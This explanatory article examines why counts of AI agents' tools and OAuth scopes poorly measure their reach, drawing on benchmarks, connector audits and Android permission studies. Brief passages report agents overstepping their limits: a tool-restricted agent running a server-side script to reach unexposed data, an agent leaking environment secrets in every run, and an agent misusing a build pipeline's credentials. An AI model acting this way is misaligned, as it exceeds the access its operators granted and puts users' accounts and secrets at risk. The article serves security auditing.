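ERPNext had the shortest list of tools, but it covered the largest share of its platform's tasks. Its seven tools can create, read and update any type of record, and the only tasks they couldn't do were ten deletions. ServiceNow's 83 tools are more specific, and none could order from the catalogue or read a dashboard. Even when a tool existed, it often accepted only some of the fields a task required. On the 120 ServiceNow tasks that the tools covered, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 24.2% of the time with the tools and 75.8% with a terminal. The tools came from ready-made servers, and Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that a more complete server could narrow the gap.

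They also tested an agent with a single tool, `api_call`, and no shell. The tool's four parameters are the method, path, body and query of a web request, so it can call any endpoint on the platform. With Sonnet 4.6, this agent succeeded on 73.5% of all tasks, compared with 32.9% for the tool lists and 72.7% for the terminal. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 79.2%, 39.2% and 78.7%. A tool can therefore replace a long list of tools without running code, as long as it has a parameter that can name any operation.

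Smaller experiments on coding agents fit the same pattern. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) limited Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI either to bash or to a single tool for running code. Pass rates were statistically tied with those of the full sets of tools, but costs differed. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), agents with only bash re-edited the same file less often than agents with a full set of tools. For the largest of the four models tested, repeat edits fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task.

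Shell access affects performance enough to distort comparisons between agents. In *MCPWorld* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, adding bash to an agent that had only MCP tools raised its success rate from 43.00% to 53.23%. *MCPWorld* recommends treating shell access as a possible confounder when comparing results across benchmarks.

Even when one tool subsumes another, a model may do a job worse with the more capable tool. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal compared three agents on questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. The agent that queried a database got every answer right. The agent with basic tools for searching and reading files scored 63.0%, and the one with a full shell scored 52.7%, although a shell can search and read files too. The gap narrowed after the testers sped up some slow commands and corrected five faulty questions.

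### What limits a code tool

Not every tool that runs code has a broad reach. The agents in the bottom row of the table from Mak and colleagues could write Python programs with loops and conditions, but the programs could act only through the listed tools. On TheAgentCompany, these agents scored 3.5 points higher than agents that called the tools directly. On APEX-Agents, they scored 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be chance. The agents with a shell beat them by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points on APEX-Agents. Part of that gap is probably due to difficulty in writing the restricted programs, since only 65% of those agents' tool calls on TheAgentCompany succeeded, compared with 92% for the shell.

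The `api_call` agent, by contrast, could call the whole API but could not write programs, and it matched the terminal. The two experiments used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a shell's advantage comes mostly from what its environment lets it reach and less from the ability to write programs.

Three features of the environment do most to determine that reach: the files the code can open, the places it can contact over the network, and the credentials it can use. The same tool, with the same name and the same `code` parameter, could run in any of these settings:

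| Files | Network | Credentials | What the code can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Nothing outside the tool; it can only calculate |
| Copies held in memory | None | None | The copies |
| None | One API, through a request function | A token with the permissions the user approved | Whatever those permissions allow on that API |
| The user's own files | Open | The user's saved keys and logins | Almost anything the user could do from that computer |

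The tool in the first row is pure, with an empty E(t), however sophisticated its programs are. The code generally needs both a network route and a credential to change anything in a private account, so removing either one is enough to prevent such changes. An open network can be dangerous even without credentials, because the code can send out any file it can read.

The second row resembles a tool that Vercel publishes. According to InfoQ (2026), its `bash` operation runs on an interpreter that starts no real shell processes or outside programs, and it can work on files held only in memory. In that case, a command to delete everything would delete only those files. An auditor who assumed from the name `bash` that the tool had full control of a computer would greatly overestimate what it can do.

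Cloudflare's server belongs in the third row. Carey explains that the model's code runs in an *isolate*, a lightweight sandbox with no file system and no environment variables (settings where developers often keep passwords and keys). By default, the code cannot fetch from outside addresses. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, the code receives a function for making API requests but never sees the credential. When users connect the server, they choose which permissions to grant, and Cloudflare limits the token to those. If a user approves only reading website settings, `execute` can only read website settings, even though its definition is the same as for a user who approves everything.

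Limiting the token's permissions reduces what the code can do through the API. Hiding the token stops the code from copying it for use elsewhere, but the code can still make every request the token allows.

Cloudflare also describes a version in which one `code` tool replaces all the tools on an existing MCP server. The code can call only those tools. Wrapping Google's Gmail server this way would cut the tool count from ten to one without changing what the agent can do. It still couldn't send email or access other services.

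### Credentials the agent inherits

The last row of the table is the riskiest, and an agent can get that much access without anyone deciding to grant it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) explains that commands an agent runs in a shell usually inherit whatever the environment provides, such as keys in environment variables, access to internal networks and the operating system's permissions. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*.

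Goel tested the effect of removing secrets from the environment variables, using a GPT-5.1 agent with five tools, including a shell. When the secrets were present, the agent leaked them in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, the agent leaked nothing in ten runs and still completed its task every time, with the same five tools. Ten runs is a small sample, and zero leaks in ten is consistent with a true rate as high as a quarter, but a drop from ten leaks to zero is very unlikely to be chance.

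Limiting which commands a shell accepts is a weaker protection than it looks. Bechard and colleagues found that when their terminal agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of its calls on ServiceNow used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests. A rule that allowed only `curl` would still have let the agent reach the whole API. They argue that it is better to limit the credential, for example by giving the agent a read-only account. Their own test system kept its credentials in environment variables that the agent could read.

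They also acknowledge that narrow tools are easier to control and audit, as long as the tools cover the work. When they don't, an agent may find a way around them. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with 83 tools had no shell, but its tools let it save a script on the ServiceNow server and run it there. It used this to reach data that none of the tools exposed.

Automated build systems create the same problem. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that works in a tightly restricted sandbox but can start a *pipeline*, an automated process that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs on other machines, often with passwords for live systems. If the agent can edit the scripts that the pipeline runs, it can use the pipeline's access as well as its own. An auditor who finds both `write_file` and `run_pipeline` on a tool list needs to treat the pair as a code tool and check what the pipeline's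 machines can reach, even though each tool looks narrow.

### Browsers and computer use

Browser tools are general-purpose too, although their count can be fairly high. The browser agent in the study by Bechard and colleagues had 21 tools, for actions such as clicking, typing and taking screenshots. A single click or keystroke does very little, but a combination of them can do nearly anything a person could on a website. In the earlier notation, most of a browser's reach is in J, the effects that need two or more tools. The 21 tools divide one general ability into small steps, while the 83 ServiceNow tools are mostly separate operations, so the two counts are almost useless for comparing how much each set of tools can do.

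A shell can't always do everything a browser can. ServiceNow lets administrators act as another user, and the browser agent did this in two clicks. It succeeded on 95% of such tasks, averaged over the four models, while the terminal agent never did, because the feature depends on cookies in the browser session. An agent could capture those cookies and reuse them from a terminal, but none of the terminal agents worked out how. The gap is clearer for ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor, which has no equivalent in the platform's public API. A shell that could install and control its own browser, with the same login, would close both gaps.

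How much an agent can do with a browser depends on which sites it can open and which accounts it is logged in to. Without logins, it can read public pages and fill in public forms, but with a finance director's saved logins, it might be able to approve payments. Computer-use tools, which control a desktop's mouse and keyboard, let the agent use every program on the machine. On an empty virtual machine with no network connection, an agent with the same tools could do almost nothing of consequence.

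## What a scope count hides

An agent's access token limits what the agent can do to an online account, even with a shell. That is a reason to count the token's scopes rather than the agent's tools, but the number of scopes depends on how finely the service's designers divided its permissions, and one scope can allow far more damage than ten others combined.

### How a scope maps to methods and resources

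In its guide to the Calendar API, Google describes a scope as a string that contains the name of the application, the kind of data and the level of access. For example, `calendar.events.readonly` covers events and allows only reading.

An API method can accept any one of several scopes. Gmail's `getProfile` method, which returns basic information about a mailbox, accepts any of five, according to Google's machine-readable description of the API. The narrowest lets an app see only the headers and labels of messages, while the broadest lets it read, send and permanently delete all of a user's email. An agent that needs only `getProfile` could hold either scope, and its scope count would be one in both cases.

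In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) collected these descriptions for 517 Google APIs. Of the 23,603 methods that require a scope, 46% accept more than one, and one method accepts any of 73. Xu compared pairs of scopes within the same API and found that 5,879 of 8,952 pairs allow exactly the same methods. A few APIs with many interchangeable scopes could account for most of those pairs, since 73 scopes form 2,628 pairs. Still, giving an agent the second scope of such a pair raises its scope count without letting it call any new methods.

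An added scope may still give the agent new data, because a scope also determines which resources the methods apply to. The permission names in Microsoft Graph, the API for an organisation's email, files and user directory, show this. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that `User.Read` lets an application read the profile of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profile of everyone in the organisation. Both permit the same operation and each adds one to the count, but at the researchers' university, which has more than 35,000 Microsoft 365 users, the second covers tens of thousands of times as many people.

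A scope count also doesn't show whether each permission is *delegated* or *application*. An application with a delegated permission acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can. An application permission requires no signed-in user and may give access to the whole organisation's mailboxes, files or chats. An auditor who records only permission names could therefore mistake access to everyone's data for access to one person's.

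Scopes also don't specify the details of each action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits a type of operation, such as making a transfer, without limiting it to the particular transfer the user's task requires. For example, the `gmail.compose` scope doesn't limit what the Gmail assistant can send or to whom.

### How designers set the count

The best evidence on how much services differ comes from Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*. MiniScope is a program that sits between an agent and its services and is meant to give the agent only the permissions it needs. To build it, the researchers matched methods to scopes for ten popular services, using each service's public documentation. The last column below shows the number of methods they counted for each service divided by the number of scopes.

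| Service | Methods | Scopes | Methods per scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Storage | 81 | 5 | 16.2 |
| Dropbox | 120 | 13 | 9.2 |
| Gmail | 79 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Outlook Calendar | 51 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Google Drive | 58 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Outlook | 44 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Notion | 32 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Zoom | 184 | 47 | 3.9 |
| Slack | 247 | 84 | 2.9 |
| Google Calendar | 37 | 17 | 2.2 |

An agent with five scopes could have every permission that Google Storage offers, or about 6% of Slack's. Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences between services to design philosophy, because some define a few broad groups of permissions and others define many narrow ones.

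The ratios in the table understate the average number of methods per scope when scopes share methods, because they count each method only once. In Google Calendar, MiniScope's map of scopes gives more than one way to access 24 of the 37 methods. For example, an agent can fetch a calendar's details with either `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly`. If each of those 24 methods belongs to at least two scopes and the other 13 to at least one, there are at least 61 method-scope pairs. The 17 scopes would then average at least 3.6 methods each, not 2.2. The true average is higher still, because the broadest scope alone covers all 37 methods.

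Designers can also change the count without changing what an agent can do. In March 2019, Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, listed five scopes for the Calendar API. In 2025, MiniScope counted 17. Google still describes the broadest scope as permission to "see, edit, share, and permanently delete" all the calendars a user can access. An agent with that scope has a count of one under either list. A developer who replaced it with three of the new narrow scopes would reduce the agent's access but triple its scope count.

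Two analysts may count a service's scopes differently even on the same date. Xu counts 14 Gmail scopes, and Zhu and colleagues count 10. Google lists four scopes that apply only to add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, and leaving those out would account for the difference.

### Ten scopes that can't change anything

Ten of Google Calendar's 17 scopes only permit reading. Eight have names ending in `readonly`, and the other two show when people are free or busy. An agent with all ten could see details such as its user's events, settings and who shares each calendar, but could not move a meeting. An agent with only the `calendar` scope could read all of that and also delete every calendar its user is allowed to delete. The first agent's scope count is ten times higher, even though the second agent can do more.

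Google offers a similar pair for its cloud services. The `cloud-platform` scope lets an app see, edit, configure and delete a customer's cloud data, while `cloud-platform.read-only` is for viewing it. Both span many products, and they count equally because each is one scope.

On Microsoft 365, common sign-in permissions inflate the count. Longo and colleagues collected the permissions of 1,069 third-party apps and found between 1 and 32 per app. Of the examples they give, the three most common are `User.Read` (48% of apps), `openid` (37%) and `profile` (36%), which are mostly for identifying the user. An app with all three has a higher count than an app with only `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which by Xu's count gives an application access to 355 endpoints without a signed-in user.

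Counts vary widely even among apps that do similar jobs. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps ask for just one permission, while others with similar functions ask for 10 to 20. Longo and colleagues used software to flag apps whose permissions were unusual for their purpose, and it flagged 139. When they compared all the apps together instead, it flagged substantially fewer, mainly those with an extreme number of permissions. An unusual set of permissions isn't necessarily dangerous, and some apps stood out because they seemed to have too few for their job. The dataset includes only apps that disclose their permissions, out of more than 8,000 that the researchers examined.

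### When names and method counts mislead

Scope names can be misleading, although reading them is clearly better than just counting scopes. For example, `calendar.events.readonly` looks as if it includes `calendar.events.public.readonly`, which covers only events on public calendars. But in MiniScope's mapping, the public scope supports every method that the general one does, plus others.

A count of methods would therefore rank the public scope as broader, although an agent with the general scope can read private events on all of the user's calendars. Zhu and colleagues found the same reversal with `calendar.events.owned`, which is limited to calendars the user owns but supports more methods than `calendar.events`. They also found that the read-only scopes for public events and for events on the user's own calendars support identical methods. MiniScope merges these two scopes into one entry,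 even though only the second could expose a private event such as a medical appointment.

Language models also have trouble with scope names. Zhu and colleagues asked five models to choose the narrowest scopes for a series of tasks. On Outlook tasks that needed several methods, the models often chose insufficient scopes. The researchers blame ambiguous names. `Mail.ReadWrite` appears to include everything in `Mail.Read`, but in their mapping it does not. The mapping comes from documentation, so this difference may reflect a gap in Microsoft's lists rather than a real restriction.

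Xu tested six newer models in a simpler setting, where every option was sufficient for the task and none contained another. When the models saw only the options' names, they chose the option with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations in each option, they chose the one with the fewest 79.9% of the time. They also chose the option with the fewest state-changing operations more often, 75.5% of the time compared with 55.8%, although they had no information about which operations changed state. The number of operations is therefore more informative than the name, even about how much an option can change.

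### Does allowing more methods make a scope more sensitive?

MiniScope relies on the rule that a scope with more methods is broader and therefore more sensitive. Writing M(s) for the set of methods that scope s allows, it places s below another scope t in its hierarchy when t allows all the same methods and at least one more:

M(s) ⊂ M(t)

This ordering is sound if both scopes cover the same resources. An agent with t can then do everything an agent with s can, so t is at least as powerful however an analyst weights the methods. This is why `calendar` belongs above `calendar.readonly`. The ordering fails for the public events scope because its extra methods apply to a smaller set of data.

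Many scopes overlap without either containing the other, and then MiniScope needs another way to choose. It takes the list of methods that an agent plans to call and looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

minimise the sum of cost(s) × x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope asks the user for scope s and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it allows, so a method that reads a record counts as much as one that deletes it.

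Xu's data contain cases where this matters. In each pair below, either option is enough for the task, and neither contains the other.

| Task | Permissions | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| | `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |
| Manage application registrations in Microsoft Graph | `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 243 | 153 |
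| | `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All` | 297 | 20 |

For BigQuery, MiniScope's cost rule would favour `bigquery`, although the task only involves reading and that scope has more than twice as many operations that change something as the read-only scope. Xu identifies these operations mainly from the type of web request, so some of the 61 in the read-only scope may be misclassified reads. In the Microsoft case, a scope count and an operation count both favour `Application.ReadWrite.All`, because it is one permission instead of two and allows 243 operations instead of 297. However, it allows more than seven times as many changes as the alternative.

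Zhu and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, writing that MiniScope's design does not depend on any particular cost model and that developers can substitute their own. Suppose a read has a weight of 1 and a change has a weight of w. For the Microsoft task, the single permission then totals 90 + 153w and the pair totals 277 + 20w, so the pair has the lower total once w exceeds about 1.4. For BigQuery, the totals are 142 + 144w and 504 + 61w, and the second, for the read-only scope, is lower once w exceeds about 4.4. Someone who considers a change only twice as serious as a read would switch to the pair for the Microsoft task but would not switch to the read-only scope for BigQuery.

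The formula also counts a method twice when two scopes share it, because it adds up the scopes' separate totals. Weighting would not fix this. Imagine a task that needs either scopes A and B together or scope C alone. A and B allow 30 methods each, of which 25 are the same, so together they allow 35. C allows 50, including all 35 of those. MiniScope would count 60 methods for A and B and 50 for C, so it would request C, giving the agent 15 more methods than necessary. Counting each method only once across A and B would correct this.

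These failures occur in a minority of cases. Xu generated tasks by grouping related methods and found that only 3.2% of the Google tasks had more than one minimal set of permissions. For the rest, containment alone was enough to choose the set. On Microsoft Graph, about 30% of tasks had more than one. When options for the same task were compared, the number of operations and the number of state-changing operations gave opposite rankings for 12.7% of pairs on Google and for 8.1% and 5.2% in the two main modes of Graph. The tasks came from the services' own lists of methods, and real agents may need different combinations. Still, counting methods usually ranks permissions for the same task correctly.

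Counting endpoints can also miss how much one method matters. An application can list and create permission grants in Microsoft Graph with either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which covers 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which covers 11. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege rating, which Xu presents as evidence that the rating hides large differences in reach. But an application that can create permission grants can open up access beyond those 11 endpoints, so Microsoft's equal rating may be more accurate than the endpoint counts suggest.

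Google puts full control of a mailbox in its "restricted" class, along with `gmail.metadata`, which doesn't show the text of messages. Permission to send email is in the lower "sensitive" class. These classes may suit decisions about privacy, but an auditor can't use them to rank scopes by write power. Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* describes a check that flags particular risky scopes, so an agent with a single scope can still trigger a warning.

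### What the ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested

Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to audit *connectors*, the ready-made links between chatbots and outside services. For each one, they recorded the permissions it requested and the actions it offered, then calculated the narrowest scopes that would cover those actions. The table shows how many API methods each set of scopes allowed.

| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: minimum | Claude: requested | Claude: minimum |
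|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| "Google Storage" (probably Google Drive) | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not audited | Not audited |

Six of the nine connectors had more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only read access, but their permissions also let them change and delete emails and events. Because the user had already authorised these actions, only the connector's software and its list of actions prevented a deletion.

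The third row appears to have the wrong label. In their discussion, Zhu and colleagues describe a Google Drive connector for Claude with an optional scope for changing and deleting files, but they never mention a Google Storage connector. They also write that Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra, so only this row could show the Drive problem. A user who declined the optional scope would presumably have had a smaller excess than the table shows.

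The number of unneeded methods is a poor guide to how serious the excess is. ChatGPT's Dropbox connector had 19 methods more than it needed, and its Gmail connector had 18. The researchers were concerned about information on sharing and collaborators in Dropbox, while the extra Gmail permissions could be used to destroy a user's email. Claude's Notion connector had only three methods more than it needed, but the table doesn't show what those three do.

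All these figures date from December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can change what their connectors request at any time, so the audit is better evidence of how overprivilege arises than of what the connectors request today.

### When no scope is narrow enough

A connector with no excess in this audit can still have permissions that its actions never use. MiniScope's minimum is the narrowest set of scopes that the service offers, which may still allow far more than the connector needs. For example, Claude's Gmail connector requested exactly the minimum, which allowed 32 methods.

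*OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) used a stricter standard. It compared the access requested by 62 apps that connect to Google services with the access each app needed to do its job, whether or not Google offered a scope that narrow. Of the 62 apps, 50 (81%) requested more than they needed. Most requested unrestricted reading and writing of a type of data when they needed only a small part of it.

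| App | Access requested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber Travel | All emails and email settings | Flight details |
| Notability | See, edit, create and delete all Google Drive files | The same, but only for Notability's own files |
| Canvas | See, edit, create and delete all Google Drive files | See files |
| Zoom | Edit and delete events on all calendars, among other permissions | See meeting details and create events |

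Most of these apps are not AI agents, but agents use the same scopes. Notability and Canvas have the same access to Google Drive, but Notability has to write to a few files, while Canvas has to read files without changing them. A count of their Drive scopes would not distinguish them from each other or from an app that needed all the access it requested.

The judgements about need are the least certain part of the study, because the researchers inferred them from descriptions of what the apps do. They checked 11 apps more closely. From the source code of Canvas and the citation manager Zotero, they confirmed that both used much less access than they requested. For apps with private source code, the researchers could see only part of what happened, since much of the data passes directly between Google and the app's servers.

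Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* explains that reviewers may ask a developer to replace a broad Drive scope with `drive.file`, which covers only the files that a user creates or opens with the app. The narrower scope might be enough for Notability's backups. Switching to it would greatly reduce the app's access without changing its scope count.

In other cases, the developer has no narrower option. Li, Tian and Jin note that Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations, so Uber has to ask for access to every email. Cronofy, which makes scheduling software, tells customers that it needs Google's full calendar scope for operations such as creating calendars. It says that this scope also permits deleting calendars, but that it has no code that can do so. That assurance is reasonable for conventional software, but it would be weaker for an agent with a shell and access to the same token.

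A developer can also end up requesting a broad scope by following the documentation closely. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, a guide to building automated workflows, lists either `calendar` or the narrower `calendar.events` for deleting an event, but only `calendar` for creating one. A developer who followed the guide to build an agent that just adds meetings would also give it the power to share and delete whole calendars.

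A single scope can give an app access to much more data than its task needs. Li, Tian and Jin built OAuthHub, which filters data on the user's device before passing it to an app. They tested it on 500 of their own emails and 97 of their own calendar events, using filters that programmers had written for a receipt-collecting app and for Zoom. On average, the filters removed 96% of the emails and 97% of the events. The dataset was small, and another mailbox might contain more receipts. But without the filter, the receipts app would have had access to all 500 emails to find the roughly 20 it needed. That access counts as one scope, however many emails the mailbox holds.

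## What a count does tell you

Developers mostly watch tool counts because agents with long tool lists tend to cost more and make more mistakes. The counts are more useful for purposes like this than for measuring how much an agent can do.

### Why long lists cause trouble

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave an example of five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens of context before a conversation starts. The number of tools is only a rough guide to how much context they use, since GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 take up about 21,000. Anthropic also found that agents most often fail by choosing the wrong tool or filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

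Researchers at Microsoft call a related problem *tool-space interference*, in which tools or agents that work well separately make a system less effective when combined. Their *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) gives the example of Magentic-One, a team of agents that can already browse the web and use a terminal. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives the team a third way to work with code on GitHub, so for each step it has to choose between the website, the command line and the server. The three can also get out of sync. For example, switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them in the terminal.

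To see how common the conditions for interference are, the researchers wrote a program called MCP Interviewer. It starts a server, records its tools and their parameters, and has GPT-4.1 write and run a test plan that calls each tool at least once. They ran it on 1,470 servers from Smithery and Docker's catalogue, which had 12,643 tools in total. Most servers had four or fewer tools, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. Parameters were usually simple, with a median nesting depth of 2, although one tool's went 20 levels deep. The researchers found 775 tools with colliding names, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`.

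The survey describes servers but doesn't measure how agents perform with them. On performance, Microsoft cites OpenAI, whose API accepted at most 128 tools and whose guide suggested fewer than 20 at a time. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that models get worse at choosing tools once they have more than 30 to 50 loaded.

Experiments confirm the effect in older and smaller models. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models found the right tool 9 to 10 percentage points less often with 100 tools than with 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. In *JTPRO* (2026), performance fell when the list grew from 500 to 1,000 tools, mainly because models chose the wrong tool. When they chose the right one, they still filled in its parameters well.

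Microsoft's researchers expected the problem to ease with newer models, and later results partly support them. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other large models did only slightly worse when they had more tools to choose from. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported that, on 250 tasks with 36 servers, the model was equally accurate whether it loaded every tool definition or searched for tools, though searching used 47% fewer tokens. Mak and colleagues likewise found that scores hardly changed when they gave 60 extra tools to agents that already had a shell.

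Accuracy can still suffer, though. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool lists that a search system produced. The model chose the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the system varied the length and usually showed fewer. When the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, the gap widened to 60.9% against 76.8%. A short list can also leave out the right tool. On ToolBench, a collection of 3,251 tools, a fixed list of five never included tools that the search had ranked sixth to twentieth, while the variable list included 16.7% of them because it was sometimes longer.

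### Fewer choices with the same reach

These results concern the tools visible to a model when it makes a choice. Hidden tools still count towards reach, so a developer can shorten the visible list without restricting the agent.

GitHub did this with Copilot Chat, its coding assistant for the VS Code editor. The assistant had about 40 built-in tools, and MCP servers could add hundreds more. GitHub chose 13 core tools based on usage and performance data, including tools for reading and editing files, searching code and using a terminal. It sorted the rest into four groups, for notebooks, web pages, workspaces and testing. GitHub presents each group to the model as one "virtual tool", which the model can open to get the tools inside.

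GitHub groups tools from MCP servers in a similar way, by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It also compares the embedding of the user's request with each tool's and shows the model the closest matches immediately. If someone asks Copilot to fix a bug and merge the change, the merge tool can be visible from the start, even though it belongs to a closed group. In benchmarks, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time when the model needed it, compared with 69.0% for the fixed default list.

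With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the changes raised success rates on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a test with real users, responses finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average, which is a small gain. GitHub gives no margin of error for the success rates, so the smaller increases could be noise.

Copilot could do just as much after its opening list of built-in tools shrank from about 40 entries to 17 (13 tools and four groups), because the model could still open the groups to reach the other tools. Even if GitHub had deleted those tools, the model could have done much of the same work through the terminal.

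A shorter list can even let an agent do more, as when a developer replaces 30 narrow file and database tools with one shell on a computer that has saved logins. The model may work faster and make fewer mistakes because it no longer has to choose among 30 similar tools, but it can now do anything those logins allow. Vercel and Cloudflare also cut their lists for efficiency, not to restrict their agents. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the Microsoft research, Easterbrook and Payne advise server developers to expose as few tools as possible. That advice is sensible for performance, but a developer could follow it by merging ten narrow tools into one that accepts any command.

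### Noticing a change

A count is more informative when an auditor compares it with an earlier count for the same server. Suppose Google added a sending tool to its Gmail server. The assistant's token already permits sending, so its scopes would stay the same, and the rise from ten tools to eleven might be the only visible sign that the assistant could now send email.

Auditors have to look for such changes themselves. Servers can alter their tool lists at any time, but only 226 of the 1,470 in Microsoft's survey (15%) declared that theirs might change. The simplest precaution is to save a copy of the list when approving an agent, then fetch the list regularly and compare the two. The comparison should cover each tool's full definition as well as the total. The total would still be ten if a developer replaced a labelling tool with a sending tool, or gave an existing tool a parameter for deleting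 messages.

The two lists also need to come from the same configuration. Microsoft recorded 91 tools on GitHub's server in September 2025, while Anthropic's example two months later had 35. The counts may differ because the two companies had turned on different groups of tools, not because GitHub had removed 56.

An extra scope is worth investigating for the same reason as an extra tool, provided that both counts cover the same service, as they did in the comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' connector audit. But a count can miss new access if the platform grants permissions without telling anyone. Android sorts permissions into groups, and *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) reports that once a user has approved one of an app's permissions in a group, Android 16 still grants the app new permissions from that group automatically. A count of approvals would stay the same even though the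 app had gained access.

### Estimating the work of a review

Someone reviewing an agent has to read each tool's definition and, if possible, test the tool, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools. Ten simple tools might take an afternoon, while 91 could take more than a week.

Testing can be harder than the count suggests. MCP Interviewer planned at least one call to every tool, but it successfully called only 1,312 of the 12,643, about a tenth, partly because many popular servers require a login. GPT-4.1 also examined 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors and judged that 3,536 of them described an error. A reviewer therefore has to read the results even when no error is flagged.

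Checking how tools work in combination adds more work. A list of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten tools and 4,095 for 91. Few reviewers would check every pair, but because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools, finding joint effects becomes difficult long before reading the individual definitions does.

The estimate is unreliable when the list includes a general-purpose tool. A shell is one entry, but reviewing it means examining the whole environment it runs in.

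### When researchers counted phone permissions

Security researchers tested permission counts on phone apps more than a decade ago. At the time, Android showed users the permissions an app requested before they installed it, and installing the app meant granting all of them. Android labelled the more serious ones "dangerous". If malware requested unusually many of those, a count might help identify it.

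Felt and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, compared 11 malicious Android apps with 956 ordinary ones. The malicious apps requested an average of 6.18 dangerous permissions, against 3.46 for the ordinary apps, but the ranges overlapped completely. Two malicious apps requested fewer than the ordinary average, and 2% of ordinary apps requested more than any malicious one. Felt and colleagues concluded that the number of permissions was not enough to identify malware but could be one signal among several.

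The specific permissions were more revealing than the count. Eight of the 11 malicious apps could send text messages without asking the user, an ability criminals used to run up charges on premium-rate numbers. The researchers also tried Enck and colleagues' rules for detecting suspicious combinations of permissions. The two count-based rows below come from applying cut-offs to Felt and colleagues' published figures.

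| Rule for flagging an app | Malicious apps caught | Ordinary apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more dangerous permissions | 6 of 11 | 11% |
| 4 or more dangerous permissions | 9 of 11 | 41% |
| Permission to send texts | 8 of 11 | 4% |
| Suspicious combinations | 4 of 11 | 3.8% (in Enck and colleagues' own test) |

A count would have had to flag ten times as many ordinary apps as the single texting permission did to catch at least as many malicious ones.

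Eleven apps is a tiny sample, and counts performed better in a larger one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative Security Risk Assessment of Android Permissions and Applications*, studied 1,260 malware samples and 27,274 popular apps from Google Play. A rule flagging every app with more than 11 permissions would have flagged 50.7% of the malware and 7.3% of the popular apps. If the 7.3% rate had held across Google Play, which had more than 675,000 apps in 2012, the rule would have flagged about 49,000 of them.

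Wang and colleagues then weighted the permissions. They gave each one a likelihood, the share of apps requesting it that were malware, and an impact of 1 for a normal permission or 1.5 for a dangerous one. An app's risk was the sum over its permissions:

risk = sum of likelihood × impact

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random piece of malware gets a higher score than a random ordinary app. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their weighted score reached 0.93. Their published figures for cut-offs at 4 and 11 permissions imply an AUC of roughly 0.83 for a plain count, and finer cut-offs would probably raise it a little. The comparison favours the weighted score, because the researchers chose the value of 1.5 to maximise the AUC and apparently tested it on the same apps.

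Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012), in *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, based their scores on how rare each permission was. In their simplest version, if a share θ of apps request a permission, requesting it raises an app's score by:

ln((1 − θ) / θ)

In Peng and colleagues' 2011 collection, 2.33% of apps asked to read text messages, so that permission adds about 3.7 to an app's risk score. A permission that 40% of apps request would add about 0.4. The score is still a kind of count, but the first permission counts about nine times as much as the second. When more than half of apps request a permission, the formula gives it a negative weight, so requesting it would make an app look safer. Internet access was the only such permission, and Peng and colleagues suggest leaving it out.

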